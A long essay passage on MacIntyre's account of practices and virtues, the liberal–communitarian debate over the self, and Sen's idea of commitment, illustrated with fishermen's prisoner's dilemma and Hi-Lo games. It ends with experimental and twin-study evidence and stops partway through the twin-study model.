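MacIntyre began with a different problem. Writers disagree about which qualities are virtues. Homer's heroes count physical strength as an excellence. The New Testament praises humility, which Aristotle seems to regard as a fault, and Benjamin Franklin adds cleanliness and silence. In *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an excerpt from *After Virtue*, MacIntyre looks for a core common to these accounts, starting from what he calls a practice.

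A practice is a complex, socially established cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. People realize certain goods in trying to meet those standards, and in doing so extend both their abilities and their ideas of what the activity is for. Chess, farming, physics, architecture, and making and sustaining a family are practices, but tic-tac-toe, planting turnips and bricklaying are not.

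MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn but badly wants candy. He offers her 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and the same again if she wins. He plays so that winning is difficult but possible. As long as she plays only for candy, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. He hopes she will eventually find other reasons to play in the analysis, imagination and competition that chess calls for, at which point she would defeat only herself by cheating.

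The candy is an external good, one that the child could get in other ways. For adult players, the external goods are prestige and money. Such goods always belong to somebody, and usually the more one person has, the less there is for others. A person can get an internal good only by taking part in the practice or one very like it. The pleasure of a well-prepared sacrifice is hard even to describe without mentioning chess, and MacIntyre says that only people with experience of a practice can recognize its internal goods. One person's success in achieving these goods also tends to benefit the others who take part. When W. G. Grace found new ways of batting, he improved cricket for everyone who cared about it.

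Practices need certain virtues. A player needs honesty about her mistakes to learn from them, justice to recognize who plays better, and courage to take risks. MacIntyre concedes that a great player can be mean-spirited, but says such a player relies on the virtues of others and misses the practice's internal goods. Practices also need institutions, such as clubs and hospitals, which have to deal in money and status and so tend to corrupt the practices they support.

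### How a practice changes what a person wants

At first, the child values winning fairly and winning by cheating equally, since both earn her a dollar's worth of candy, and she ranks both above losing, which earns her half as much. A year later, she ranks a fair win first, losing a good game second, and winning by cheating last. She can also rank new outcomes, such as an elegant draw, which she could not have wanted as a beginner because she did not know what it was.

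Economists can explain such cases without assuming that tastes change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that a person who listens to music builds up skill, which makes further listening more rewarding. Similarly, the child might always have liked mental excitement and now get more of it from an hour of chess. This can explain why she plays without candy, and even why she does not cheat, if cheating is not exciting.

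MacIntyre says that newcomers to a practice have to subject their "attitudes, choices, preferences and tastes" to the best standards it has reached. He argues that someone who trusts his own ear on first hearing Bartók's late quartets will never learn to hear them. A child learning chess also has to trust better players before she can see that they are right, and she later thinks she was wrong about what makes a game good. On Stigler and Becker's account, she only lacked skill. MacIntyre's account fits better with what people say about learning an art, though it leaves open whether they are right.

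In a 1994 reply to critics, MacIntyre made the same point about work by comparing two fishing crews. One crew fishes for wages, and both its members and the owners would do something else if it paid better. Members of the other may also have joined for a share of the catch, but they have come to care about fishing well and about one another. They carry on through bad years, and when a man drowns, the whole village mourns him. An observer who saw the crews only in good years could not tell them apart by their hours or catches.

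A practice that educates people's preferences may educate them badly. A bullfighter can say that outsiders are incompetent to judge his art, and MacIntyre's account supports him on the goods internal to bullfighting. But outsiders can see that the bull is suffering without any training in the practice. MacIntyre accepts that some practices may be evil, so he needs a standard from outside any single practice, and he looks for it in the narrative unity of a whole life.

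### Stories and traditions

Different practices also make conflicting demands on a person. The painter Paul Gauguin, whom MacIntyre mentions, neglected almost everything else for art, and no one can use the standards of painting to judge whether that was worth it. MacIntyre thinks that a person needs some idea of her life as a whole to answer such questions, and that a life has the unity of a story.

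MacIntyre argues for this from ordinary actions. A man digging in his garden may be taking exercise, preparing for winter or pleasing his wife, and an observer cannot tell which without knowing something about the history of the garden or the marriage. In the same way, MacIntyre says, people cannot decide what to do without knowing which stories they are already part of. They enter these stories as somebody's child, as members of a trade, as citizens. Cohen quotes MacIntyre's phrase for what such ties provide, "the given of my life".

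MacIntyre thinks the things people inherit include moral debts. He criticizes Americans who say they owe black Americans nothing because they never owned a slave, and young Germans who think that what the Nazis did to the Jews has no bearing on how they should treat Jews today. Both groups see themselves as separate from their country's history. Even if he is right, it does not follow that people must accept their community's moral outlook. MacIntyre himself says they need not, and that rebelling against an inherited identity is one way of living with it.

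Galen Strawson objected in "Against Narrativity" (2004) that some people, himself included, do not experience their lives as stories and live perfectly well. MacIntyre can reply that their actions still have histories, even if they don't dwell on them. That reply supports his claim about understanding action, but not his stronger claim that a good life takes the form of a quest in which a person gradually learns what she is looking for, since a contented man who takes each year as it comes is not obviously missing anything.

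MacIntyre describes a tradition as an argument that continues over generations, partly about what the tradition is for. In a hospital with a living tradition, people disagree about what good medicine is. Once they merely repeat what their predecessors did, the tradition is dying. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he adds that a tradition can fail by its own standards when its members meet problems they cannot solve within it. They may then find in a rival tradition both a solution and an explanation of why their own tradition failed.

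For MacIntyre, tradition is a source of criticism as well as loyalty. Medicine gives him good examples, because patients recover or die whatever their doctors believe. A code of honour is harder to test. A colonel who lives by such a code may never notice a problem he cannot solve, because he does not count a widow's grief as a problem for the code.

### Depending on other people

In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), MacIntyre tied these ideas to the human body. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* describes the book as a study of people's social needs and debts, and of the community's part in forming "an independent practical reasoner". Everyone begins life helpless, most people are ill or injured at some point, and many need care at the end of their lives. MacIntyre complained that philosophers had usually written about the sick and disabled as people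 whom "we" might help, as though "we" were always well.

MacIntyre thinks that communities survive through networks of giving and receiving, in which people give according to need and often receive from someone other than the person they helped. Unlike a party to a contract, a mother cannot know what her baby will need, or whether the child will ever be able to repay her. When the child grows up, she may owe most to a disabled neighbour who has never done anything for her.

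Dependence also explains how people learn to question their desires. A small child doesn't yet ask whether what she wants is good for her. To ask this, she has to be able to stand back from the want, and she learns to do so from adults who care about her good and not only about pleasing her. Later she must learn to disagree with those adults too. A liberal can welcome this account, which implies that people depend on others to acquire the ability to revise their ends, an ability Rawls prized.

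Cohen sees a contradiction in the wider communitarian case. Communitarians say that liberals are wrong to describe people as independent individuals, but they also complain that modern society is full of such people. If the complaint is true, he argues, the liberal description is accurate. If people have a deeper self that longs for community, that longing would have to come from somewhere other than an individualist society, so part of the self would be independent of society after all.

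The first half of this dilemma fails, because people can be wrong about themselves. A businessman may think he is self-made while relying on his wife, his employees and the courts, and the mistake will affect how he votes. Sandel describes modern citizens this way, as "more entangled, but less attached, than ever before." Cohen's argument is stronger against the claim that everybody secretly wants a closer community. Some people clearly don't, and liberals are happy to let the others form one.

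### Ties that people cannot shed

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, agreed with the communitarians that people find things worthwhile within a culture they did not choose, and that nobody deliberates free of all attachments. When Nell considers giving up the boat, she compares one life full of attachments with another. Like Dewey, Kymlicka thought that she can hold different ends fixed on different occasions. Liberals therefore need to claim only that "no end or goal is exempt from possible re-examination", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. Sandel also accepts that people can redraw the boundaries of the self, so he and Kymlicka seem to have little left to disagree about.

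In the encyclopedia, the political theorist Daniel Bell offers the communitarians one more reply, that some ties may go so deep that a person cannot give them up without breaking down. He suggests as examples a child's attachment to its mother and the identity of an Inuk, who could not simply decide to stop being Inuit. One such tie would refute the claim that people can revise all their ends.

But Kymlicka wrote of "re-examination", and people can re-examine an attachment they are unable to give up. A grown man can examine his love for a mother who beat him, conclude that she does not deserve it, and still love her. Losing this love would hurt him, which gives other people a reason to be gentle with him but does not show that he owes her obedience. People may also need more legal protection for deeper attachments, since a state that forces believers to renounce their faith does more harm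 if they cannot do so sincerely.

Bell concludes that the debate about the self was "somewhat misconceived", because liberals never needed a theory of the self to defend rights. Even if people have ends they cannot revise, rights still bring security, political stability and economic modernization. Communitarians therefore did not undermine liberal politics by refuting such a theory. English-speaking philosophers had largely dropped the dispute by the early 1990s, although Barman and Panda (2025) still defend Rawls's conception of the self against Sandel in *Reassessing the Self*.

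Bell is right that neither politics follows from a theory of the self. His own reasons for rights are weaker, because they would support persecuting a small sect wherever that made a country richer and more stable. Rawls wanted rights that did not depend on such calculations. He could base them on the wrongness of persecuting people, whether or not they chose their faith.

The nature of the self still matters when someone has to decide how much weight to give people's preferences. Donald Thornton, who managed a department in a Connecticut store, refused to work on Sundays for religious reasons. A state law gave employees the right to take their Sabbath off, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1985. Sandel complains that the judges treated keeping the Sabbath as one more preference about days off, when Thornton regarded it as a duty. If a colleague wanted Sundays off for golf, both men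 would rank a free Sunday above a day's pay, and a manager who knew only their rankings would have no reason to treat them differently. Rawls would have distinguished the two men, because he argued that the parties in the original position would insist on liberty of conscience. They might turn out to have religious obligations, and nobody who takes such obligations seriously would gamble with them.

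## Sen on commitment and acting for goals that are not one's own

Donald Thornton lost his job as a manager because he refused to work on Sundays. An economist who assumes that people always do what is best for themselves will conclude that he benefited more from having Sundays free than from keeping the job. Amartya Sen allows that Thornton may have known he would be worse off and refused anyway because he thought he should.

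Sen calls this motive commitment, an idea he introduced in "Rational Fools" (1977). In "Goals, Commitment, and Identity" (1985), he went further and claimed that people sometimes act for goals that are not their own. Most of his philosophical critics accept that people can knowingly choose what is worse for them, but several have argued that the later claim makes no sense.

### Torture and two apples

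Suppose a man hears that the police in another country are torturing prisoners. If the news makes him ill, Sen calls his response sympathy, because his own welfare depends on how the prisoners are doing. If he feels no worse but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, Sen calls his response commitment. Commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare," Sen writes in a passage quoted in the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments*.

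In his other example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second immediately takes the large apple. The first boy protests that this is unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one, of course. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one.

The second boy assumes that people always choose what they want. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because his friend's pleasure meant more to him than a few extra bites, he should be content now that his friend has the large one. His anger suggests that he wanted the large apple and would have left it only out of politeness. A ranking of who ends up with which apple can't explain why he minds getting the one he would have picked.

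In *Sen's Apples*, Mark Peacock interprets the boy's commitment as following a social norm against his own interest. Peacock also discusses the philosopher Geoffrey Brennan, who doubts that the example shows what Sen says it does. The first boy may instead have offered the choice hoping that his friend would politely take the small apple, and he risks nothing by saying afterwards that he would have taken it himself. But Sen's argument only requires that a boy could sincerely choose the small apple and still be annoyed to be given it, and most people have at some time taken the smaller slice of cake and at another been annoyed to be handed it.

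Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, separates the feeling of sympathy from any action it prompts. If Ana's aunt recovers in hospital and Ana is happier as a result, that is sympathy in Sen's sense, even if Ana had nothing to do with the recovery. Peacock thinks that Sen also requires Ana to know about the recovery. If a false report of it cheers her up, her welfare depends on her belief and not on how her aunt is doing.

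If Ana visits her aunt out of sympathy and has a one in four chance of cheering her up, the gain Ana can expect from her aunt's happiness is a quarter of what she would feel if the visit succeeded. Sen calls such action egoistic "in an important sense", because someone who is hurt by another person's pain will feel better for relieving it. But as Peacock points out, Ana may be trying to make her aunt happier and end up happier herself as a by-product, or she may be visiting in order to feel better. Her own welfare is her goal only in the second case.

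Commitment also depends on the person's reason for acting. In "Rational Fools", Sen first defines it as choosing an act that one expects to bring less personal welfare than another available act. He then widens the definition to include acts that happen to be best for the person, if he would still have chosen them in some situation where they were not. Suppose Ana has promised to visit the ward, and she learns that the patients play cards on Saturdays, which she will enjoy more than the concert. If she would have gone even when she expected to enjoy the concert more, she is acting on a commitment.

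An observer who sees Ana go in can't tell whether she is acting from commitment. Sen accepts this, and says that evidence of commitment has to include introspection and discussion as well as choices. The claim that Ana is committed is still easier to refute than the doctrine that everybody maximizes utility. The observer can see what she does on Saturdays when nobody is playing cards, and those choices could show that she isn't.

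### Truthfulness and reputation

Sen illustrates life without commitment through a story in which a stranger asks a local the way to the railway station. The local points him to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open it and see whether it contains anything valuable. Neither man has made a mistake in pursuing his own interests.

In *Commitment as Motivation*, Cudd lists voting, paying for public goods, working conscientiously and telling the truth among Sen's examples of commitment. People mostly give strangers the right directions, for instance. She considers the reply that people keep promises because a reputation for honesty benefits them in the end. She answers that people sometimes feel moved by a reason that isn't one of their desires. She adds that once economists stop restricting themselves to outward behaviour, their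 theory gives them no need to explain this away.

People's feelings about their own motives are weak evidence, since people like to think well of themselves. Cases where no reputation is at stake, such as giving directions to a tourist one will never see again, are better evidence. Experimenters have since studied promises made under such conditions.

### Why one ordering is not enough

Sen objected to using one ordering for a person's welfare, choices and moral judgments because the three can rank the same options differently.

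Suppose a woman gives up her office job to nurse her father because she thinks she owes it to him. She finds the work lonely and exhausting, and she would be much better off in the office. An official who treats her choice as a measure of her welfare will wrongly conclude that she is better off nursing and has lost nothing by giving up her pay. If he instead ranks her welfare correctly, with the office first, and uses that ranking to predict her choice, he will wrongly predict that she keeps her job.

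Her moral judgments may form another ordering. She may think that her brother ought to do half the nursing and that she ought to write to her father's old friends, though she never does.

Cudd connects this with Sen's later distinction between a person's well-being and her agency, which is her pursuit of whatever she values. The nurse can exercise her agency by meeting an obligation that reduces her well-being. The standard model includes her well-being only to the extent that she gives it weight in her preference ordering. If she ruins her back and never thinks about it, the model omits the damage.

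The economist John Harsanyi had already proposed giving each person two preference orderings, one personal and one impartial and ethical. Sen thought this was an advance but still too simple. A miner who joins a strike in which he will lose more than he can ever gain is acting against his own interests, but he isn't being impartial either, since he favours other miners over the mine's customers. Sen thinks much committed action is on behalf of such groups. *Amartya Sen's commitments* adds that Harsanyi's two orderings do not determine what a person should do when they conflict.

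Sen suggested ranking the orderings themselves, for example by how moral they are. The nurse could then say which ordering she would like to act on, but this does not determine which one she will act on.

### Three assumptions about the self

By 1985, Sen thought that the phrase "self-interest" covered three assumptions, and that a person could satisfy some of them without the others:

- Self-centred welfare: a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption, so other people's fortunes do not affect it.
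- Self-welfare goal: her only goal is to maximize her own welfare, or its expected value when she is unsure what will happen.
- Self-goal choice: she makes every choice in pursuit of her own goals, whatever those are, and the fact that other people have goals too does not restrain her.

Sympathy violates the assumption of self-centred welfare. If Ana can't sleep for worrying about her aunt and pays for a better doctor so that she herself can rest, her welfare depends on her aunt's health. But her goal is still her own welfare, and she still acts on her own goal.

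Commitment can break either of the other assumptions. A childless man who leaves his savings to build a school he will not live to see has a goal other than his own welfare, but it is still his goal, so self-goal choice holds. Another man's only goal is his own welfare, but he doesn't push in front of an old woman in a queue, even when he could get away with it, because she is waiting too. This breaks self-goal choice, because he does not choose purely in pursuit of his own goal.

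Economists have readily given up the assumption of self-centred welfare. Cudd says that most economic theory does not need it and that it is plainly false of individuals, though she notes the political scientist Keith Dowding's view that it is accurate enough for estimating the demand of large numbers of people. In the abstract of *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality*, Sen credits Gary Becker and others with broadening the content of self-interest, but objects that they still treat rational people as pursuing only self-interest. He adds that people can follow rules that go beyond their own goals, even if some of those goals are unselfish.

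### Two fishermen

A hypothetical case shows why Sen also questioned self-goal choice. Tom and Will fish from the same harbour and have agreed to stay off a nursery ground where young fish grow. Either could fish there at night without the other seeing. The table gives their earnings for the season in thousands of pounds, with Tom's first.

| | Will keeps the agreement | Will breaks it |
|---|---|---|
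| Tom keeps the agreement | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Tom breaks it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each man wants only to earn as much as he can. If Will keeps the agreement, Tom earns 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If Will breaks it, Tom earns 1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. Tom therefore does better by breaking the agreement whatever Will does, and Will is in the same position. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both men break the agreement and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each by keeping it.

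Enough sympathy would get Tom and Will out of this dilemma. Suppose, as in Edgeworth's formula, that Tom values each pound Will earns at a fraction λ of one of his own. If Will keeps the agreement, Tom gets 3 + 3λ by keeping it too and 5 by breaking it, so he will keep it if λ is at least 2/3, which is a lot of sympathy to have for a business rival. If Will breaks it, a λ of 1/4 is enough for Tom to keep it.

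The prospect of future seasons can also give the men a reason to keep the agreement. Suppose that after each season there is a probability p of another, and that once either man breaks the agreement, both will break it from then on. Tom can expect 3/(1 − p) in total if they both keep the agreement, and 5 + p/(1 − p) if he breaks it now. He does at least as well by keeping it if p is at least one half. But if both men know that the ground will close after ten seasons, neither has any future earnings to protect in the tenth, so both will break the agreement then. They therefore have no reason to keep it in the ninth, and so on back to the first.

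Unselfish goals do not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose Tom gives everything he earns to the hospital in his village, and Will gives everything to the hospital in his. Neither man is pursuing his own welfare, but each hospital still gets more if its own fisherman breaks the agreement. If each man chooses purely to advance his own goal, both hospitals will get less than if both men had kept the agreement.

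### Acting on an "as if" ordering

Sen had suggested a way out in a 1974 paper, "Choice, Orderings and Morality". People could act as if they had a different ordering from the one they really have. For Tom, the two orderings might be:

| | What Tom wants | The ordering he acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Only Tom breaks the agreement | 1st (he earns 5) | 2nd |
| Both keep it | 2nd (he earns 3) | 1st |
| Both break it | 3rd (he earns 1) | 3rd |
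| Only Tom keeps it | 4th (he earns 0) | 4th |

If Tom acts on the second ordering, he will keep the agreement as long as he expects Will to keep it. If Will does the same and they trust each other, each man earns 3, which is better than 1 by his real ordering.

Tom still wants the 5. If Will released him from the agreement, he would go to the nursery ground that night. If he cared about Will's earnings nearly as much as his own, he would stay away even if released, because his extra 2 would cost Will 3. Peacock notes that Sen's later description of people who break self-goal choice closely resembles this account of acting on an "as if" ordering.

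But Tom needs a reason to act on an ordering that isn't his. Profit alone can't be that reason, because once Will is keeping the agreement, Tom profits more by breaking it. If he adopts the second ordering only for the money, he will drop it the first time he can cheat unseen. Acting on the "as if" ordering could make both men better off, but Sen still has to explain why they would do so.

### Rules that people take for granted

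Sen's explanation in the 1985 essay is that people identify with groups. One effect is that members of a community accept certain rules about how to treat one another. They take the case for following these rules for granted, so they don't ask each time what they will gain or how it will serve their goals. Tom stays off the nursery ground because nobody in this harbour fishes there, and on most nights he doesn't consider it.

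Dewey would have called this conduct a habit, and like him, Sen does not think it is good just because a group expects it. Cudd quotes Sen's remark that "the mixture of selfish and selfless behavior" is characteristic of group loyalty. The striking miner gives up his wages for the union's sake, but the union will also win him a rise if the strike succeeds. His loyalty may harm people outside the union or serve a bad cause.

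Sen thinks that factories depend on such rules too. A manager can't watch everyone all the time or measure what each person has contributed, so a firm whose workers did only what it paid them to do would get little done. Fear of dismissal and hope of promotion are surely part of the explanation for why workers do more, but they explain less well why a nurse on a night shift turns a sleeping patient every two hours when nobody would know if she didn't.

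Taking a rule for granted explains why Tom doesn't usually think of cheating. It explains less on the night when his engine has broken down, he is short of money, and he has thought of little but cheating all day. If he still keeps away from the ground, he must see some reason to. Philosophers have mostly argued about what kind of reason this could be.

### Pettit's objection

In 2005, the journal *Economics and Philosophy* published a symposium on Sen's argument, with a reply from Sen. In their introduction, *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, Peter and Schmid (2005) explained that the argument depends on separating commitment from both narrow self-interest and sympathy. One contributor, the philosopher Philip Pettit, divided commitment into two kinds.

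In goal-modifying commitment, a person acquires new goals. Tom was interested only in money, and now he also wants to be a man who keeps his word. In goal-displacing commitment, a person acts on a goal that is not his own. Tom still wants only money, but he sets that goal aside and acts on Will's goals, or the harbour's, without adopting them.

Pettit accepts goal-modifying commitment, which fits easily into rational choice theory once the theory allows unselfish goals. He rejects goal-displacing commitment because he thinks anyone who acts intentionally is pursuing a goal of their own. If Tom deliberately turns his boat away from the nursery ground, he is trying to bring something about, and that is his goal. He may have taken the goal from Will, but it must become his own before it can move him to act.

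Cudd turns this into a dilemma. If the goal that moves Tom is not his own, something outside him is moving him, and he isn't really acting. If it is his own, nothing has displaced his goals.

Sen responds to this kind of criticism in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) with the example of an airline passenger who is enjoying the sun from her window seat. The man beside her asks her to lower the blind so that he can see his screen to play a computer game. She thinks the game is a silly waste of time, but she lowers the blind. She doesn't share his goal and might prefer that he failed to achieve it, but she thinks she should not stand in his way. Sen says she is following a rule of decent behaviour.

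Pettit can reply that being considerate is one of the passenger's goals. That may be true, but a goal and a rule can require different things. If her goal were to maximise considerate behaviour, she might refuse the request in order to teach her neighbour not to bother people, and so make two later flights more pleasant. Someone following a rule would not reason this way, because the rule is about how to behave towards the man who is asking. *Sen's Apples* relates commitment to agent-relative reasons, which are reasons that refer to the person who has them. Ana's promise, for example, gives her a reason to keep it herself, rather than to bring about as much promise-keeping as she can.

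Pettit could still describe the passenger's goal as being considerate herself, to this man, now. He could restate any rule as a goal in this way. But the restatement doesn't help explain what she did, because we have to know which rule she was following before we can identify her goal. It protects self-goal choice from counterexamples only by making it true by definition, much as "utility" can be defined so that every consistent person maximizes it.

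Cudd offers a different solution. She thinks some commitments are tacit, meaning that people act on them without being aware of them. A Londoner who stands on the right of an escalator may not be thinking of letting others pass, and may have no goal beyond reaching the platform, yet she is following a norm about where to stand. Cudd therefore bases agency on following norms as well as pursuing goals. This account fits the escalator example, but in Sen's most important cases, such as the man who campaigns against torture, people are fully aware of their commitments.

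### Hausman on the word "preference"

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, thinks much of the trouble comes from the word "preference", which Sen uses for several things, including what a person would enjoy, what would benefit her and how she ranks her options. Sen can therefore say that a committed person chooses against her preferences. Hausman recommends using the word only for an all-things-considered ranking, in which the person has already taken account of her enjoyment, duties, loyalties and anything else that matters to her.

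In Hausman's sense, the boy with the apples prefers to take the small one, because he counts politeness as well as taste. The woman who nurses her father prefers nursing to the office. Her preference does not show that nursing is better for her, and Hausman agrees with Sen that economists have often made the mistake of inferring this. But he sees no need to say she acts against her preferences, since her commitment helps determine them.

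This is a useful way to talk, and economists who adopt it can stop arguing about whether people are selfish. It also changes how they should describe the fishermen, because the numbers in the table are sums of money. If Tom ranks keeping faith with Will above an extra £2,000, then by his all-things-considered ranking he isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, and it isn't strange that he keeps the agreement.

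Yet the ranking records only Tom's conclusion. Two men might both rank keeping the agreement first, one because he is fond of Will and the other because he thinks a promise binds him. If Will moves away and strangers buy his boat, the first man will start fishing the nursery ground and the second won't. To predict this, an economist needs to know the men's reasons for their ranking, and Sen wanted the theory to include those reasons.

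Hausman's proposal also assumes that a person can choose rationally using only a ranking of everything that could happen and beliefs about what other people will do. A simple game raises a difficulty for this assumption.

### Towing a net together

Tom and Will have bought a net that takes two boats to tow. The north ground has more fish than the south. Their radios have failed, so each man has to choose a ground and hope to find his partner there. Again, the numbers are their earnings in thousands of pounds.

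| | Will goes north | Will goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Tom goes north | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Tom goes south | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this Hi-Lo. Neither man has any reason to cheat, and both rank the outcomes the same way. Obviously they should both go north.

This is surprisingly hard to derive from the standard theory, in which each man asks what he should do given what he expects the other to do. If Tom thinks there is a probability q that Will goes north, he can expect to earn 2q by going north and 1 − q by going south, so he should go north if q is more than one third. But what Will does depends on what he expects of Tom, which depends on what he thinks Tom expects of him. If each man expects the other to go south, each is right to go south. Both would do better if they both went north, but neither could do better by changing his own choice alone.

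Tom might reason that he has no idea what Will is going to do, assume an even chance of each choice, and go north. That is the right choice, but he reaches it only by treating Will's decision as a coin toss. If Will is reasoning as carefully as Tom, the chance that he goes north isn't one half. The economists Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed that rational players in such games choose the equilibrium that is best for all of them. This principle also gives the right answer, but they added it to the theory of individual choice rather than deriving it from that theory.

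### What should we do?

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed that people in this situation ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Each man compares pairs of actions, one for each boat, finds that the best pair is for both to go north, and then does his part. Tom can work out which plan is best without first predicting Will's choice. Sugden and Bacharach called this team reasoning, and Bacharach's fullest account of it, *Beyond Individual Choice*, came out in 2006, after his death.

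Hi-Lo matters to the dispute about commitment because it involves no sacrifice. In the prisoner's dilemma, an economist can always say that a man who cooperates must care about something besides money. In Hi-Lo there is no further motive to add, since both men already rank the outcomes the same way by money alone. Team reasoning changes how they get from that ranking to a choice.

The same reasoning applies to the nursery ground. Suppose the team wants to maximize its members' average earnings. The average is 3 if both keep the agreement, 2.5 if one of them breaks it, and 1 if both do. A man who asks what the two of them should do will therefore conclude that he should keep it, but if he asks only what he should do himself, he will conclude that he should break it.

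Team reasoning runs into difficulty if the other man cannot be trusted. When Will breaks the agreement, the average is still higher if Tom keeps it (2.5) than if he breaks it too (1), because Will's 5 counts as much as anybody's. A team reasoner who looked only at the average would go on keeping an agreement with a man who cheated him every season. Sugden avoids this by requiring assurance, so that a person has reason to do his part only if he can be confident that the others will do theirs. Bacharach was more interested in what makes people think of themselves as a team, and suggested that seeing how much they depend on one another can prompt it.

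The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson had reached a similar position in her discussion of Sen, "Unstrapping the Straitjacket of 'Preference'" (2001). She argues that people must settle who they are before they can tell which principle of choice is rational for them. If Tom thinks of himself as an isolated individual, he should break the agreement. If he and Will regard themselves as "we", they need a principle they can act on together, and "break it whatever the other does" is a poor one. For Anderson, committed action means acting on a principle that makes sense for the group to follow.

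Hans Bernhard Schmid (2005) responds to Pettit more directly in *Beyond Self-Goal Choice*, analysing commitment in terms of shared desires. Pettit is right that Tom must be the one who acts and must understand what he is doing, but it doesn't follow that the desire behind the action has to be Tom's alone. When two people carry a piano upstairs, each intentionally lifts one end, but neither wants their end upstairs for its own sake. They want to get the piano up, and each person's goal of lifting their end makes sense only as part of that.

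### How much of the claim survives

Pettit could accept all this and still say, correctly, that Tom has the goal of going north when he is on his way there. Sen was wrong if he meant that people can act intentionally without having any goal of their own, and his wording can sometimes be read this way.

A better version of Sen's claim is about how people reason. People don't always start from their own goals and look for the action that serves them best. Tom may instead start from a plan that is best for himself and Will, or from a rule that he owes it to Will to follow, and derive his immediate goal from that. Pettit's point about intentional action does not count against this version. The passenger and piano-mover examples both support it, but the Hi-Lo game supports it most strongly, because neither man can work out where to go from their goals alone, even with a complete and accurate list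 of them.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because an experimenter who sees people choosing north can't tell whether they reasoned as a team or just assumed that a bigger number would attract everyone. Sen's milder claim, that people can choose what they expect to be worse for themselves, doesn't depend on this argument. Pettit's goal-modifying commitment and Hausman's all-things-considered ranking both allow for such choices. Researchers would need experiments to find out how often people make them.

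Team reasoning also leaves open which team a person should reason with. Tom could ask what he and Will should do, what the whole harbour should do, or what his family should do. His family might do best if he broke the agreement and nobody found out. Anderson says that Tom has to settle who he is first, but he belongs to all of these groups, so that doesn't tell him which of them to think of as "we". Sen thinks Tom has to decide for himself how much each group matters.

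A person who acts for a group's goals may also decide badly. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, the police question two criminals in separate rooms. Each will get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both will get off lightly if both keep quiet. If they ask what they should do as a team, they will keep quiet, so the people they robbed have good reason to hope that each criminal thinks only of himself.

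## What experiments and twin studies show

The two fishermen and the duelling officer are invented, and readers may doubt that real people behave like them. Evidence can help answer two of the questions they raise: whether the people around us shape what we care about, and whether people keep commitments that neither self-interest nor sympathy explains.

### A year with a mentor

Dewey thought that a child's desires depend on how other people respond to her. Observing that kind parents have kind children does not establish this, because the parents also pass on their genes. A better test is to assign some children new companions at random.

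*The Formation of Prosociality* (Kosse, Deckers and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Germany with a programme that pairs primary school children with volunteer mentors, mostly university students. Mentor and child spend an afternoon together each week for a year, cooking, visiting a zoo or talking. The researchers recruited nearly 600 children from disadvantaged families, offered mentors to about 200 of them, chosen at random, and used the rest as a control group. They measured prosociality by how many tokens the children gave away in games, how much the children said they trusted people, and how helpful their mothers said they were.

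The children offered a mentor became more prosocial than the control group, and the difference was still there two years later. It was roughly as large as the gap between disadvantaged children and those from better-off homes.

An economist could explain the mentored children's answers about trust by saying they had only learned that people are nicer than they thought, but that wouldn't explain why a child gives tokens to a stranger who can't repay her. The mothers' reports are weaker evidence, since the mothers knew whether their child had a mentor. The experiment also doesn't show which part of the mentoring changed the children. It could have been the mentor's example, the conversation or simply the attention.

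Kosse and colleagues also found that children were more prosocial if their mothers had prosocial attitudes and did more activities with them. Because the children weren't randomly assigned to mothers, this finding cannot separate the effects of upbringing from those of inheritance.

### Bargaining in fifteen societies

A mentor changes one child's surroundings, but Dewey also claimed that whole societies form people differently. For *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues looked for such differences using bargaining games that field researchers ran in fifteen small societies of foragers, herders and farmers.

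In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, often a day's wages or more, with a responder. If the responder rejects the division, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money will accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expects this will offer as little as possible.

No group played this way. The average offer ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Students in industrial countries usually offer between 40 and 50 per cent. The Machiguenga almost never rejected low offers. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes rejected offers of more than half, which the researchers linked to a local custom that accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt.

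Groups that traded more in markets, and those whose livelihood depended more on cooperating outside the family, tended to make higher offers. Within a group, a person's wealth, age or market dealings did not reliably predict their offer. This suggests that the players drew on rules they shared with their neighbours. In another game, players contributed to a common pot. Some of the Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya, recognized it as *harambee*, their word for collecting money for a school or road.

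Fifteen groups is a small sample, though, and the groups differ in religion, size and much else besides trade. Proposers may also make high offers because they fear rejection, so part of the variation could reflect what people expect of others rather than what they care about. The link with markets also doesn't show that competing makes people kinder. In a later project, researchers randomly assigned 18,123 people to 45 experiments, designed by different teams, that tested whether competition affects moral behaviour. Overall, competition made moral behaviour slightly worse.

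### How twin studies divide up differences

Twin studies address how much of the difference between two children from the same home is inborn, a question Dewey left open. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together.

Suppose that researchers score many pairs of twins on how much they value tradition. They divide the variance, which measures how much people's scores differ, into three shares. A is the share due to genes, C the share due to surroundings that make twins in the same home alike, and E the share due to everything that makes them differ. The simplest model assumes that

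- the correlation between identical twins = A + C
- the correlation between fraternal twins = ½A + C
- A + C + E = 1.

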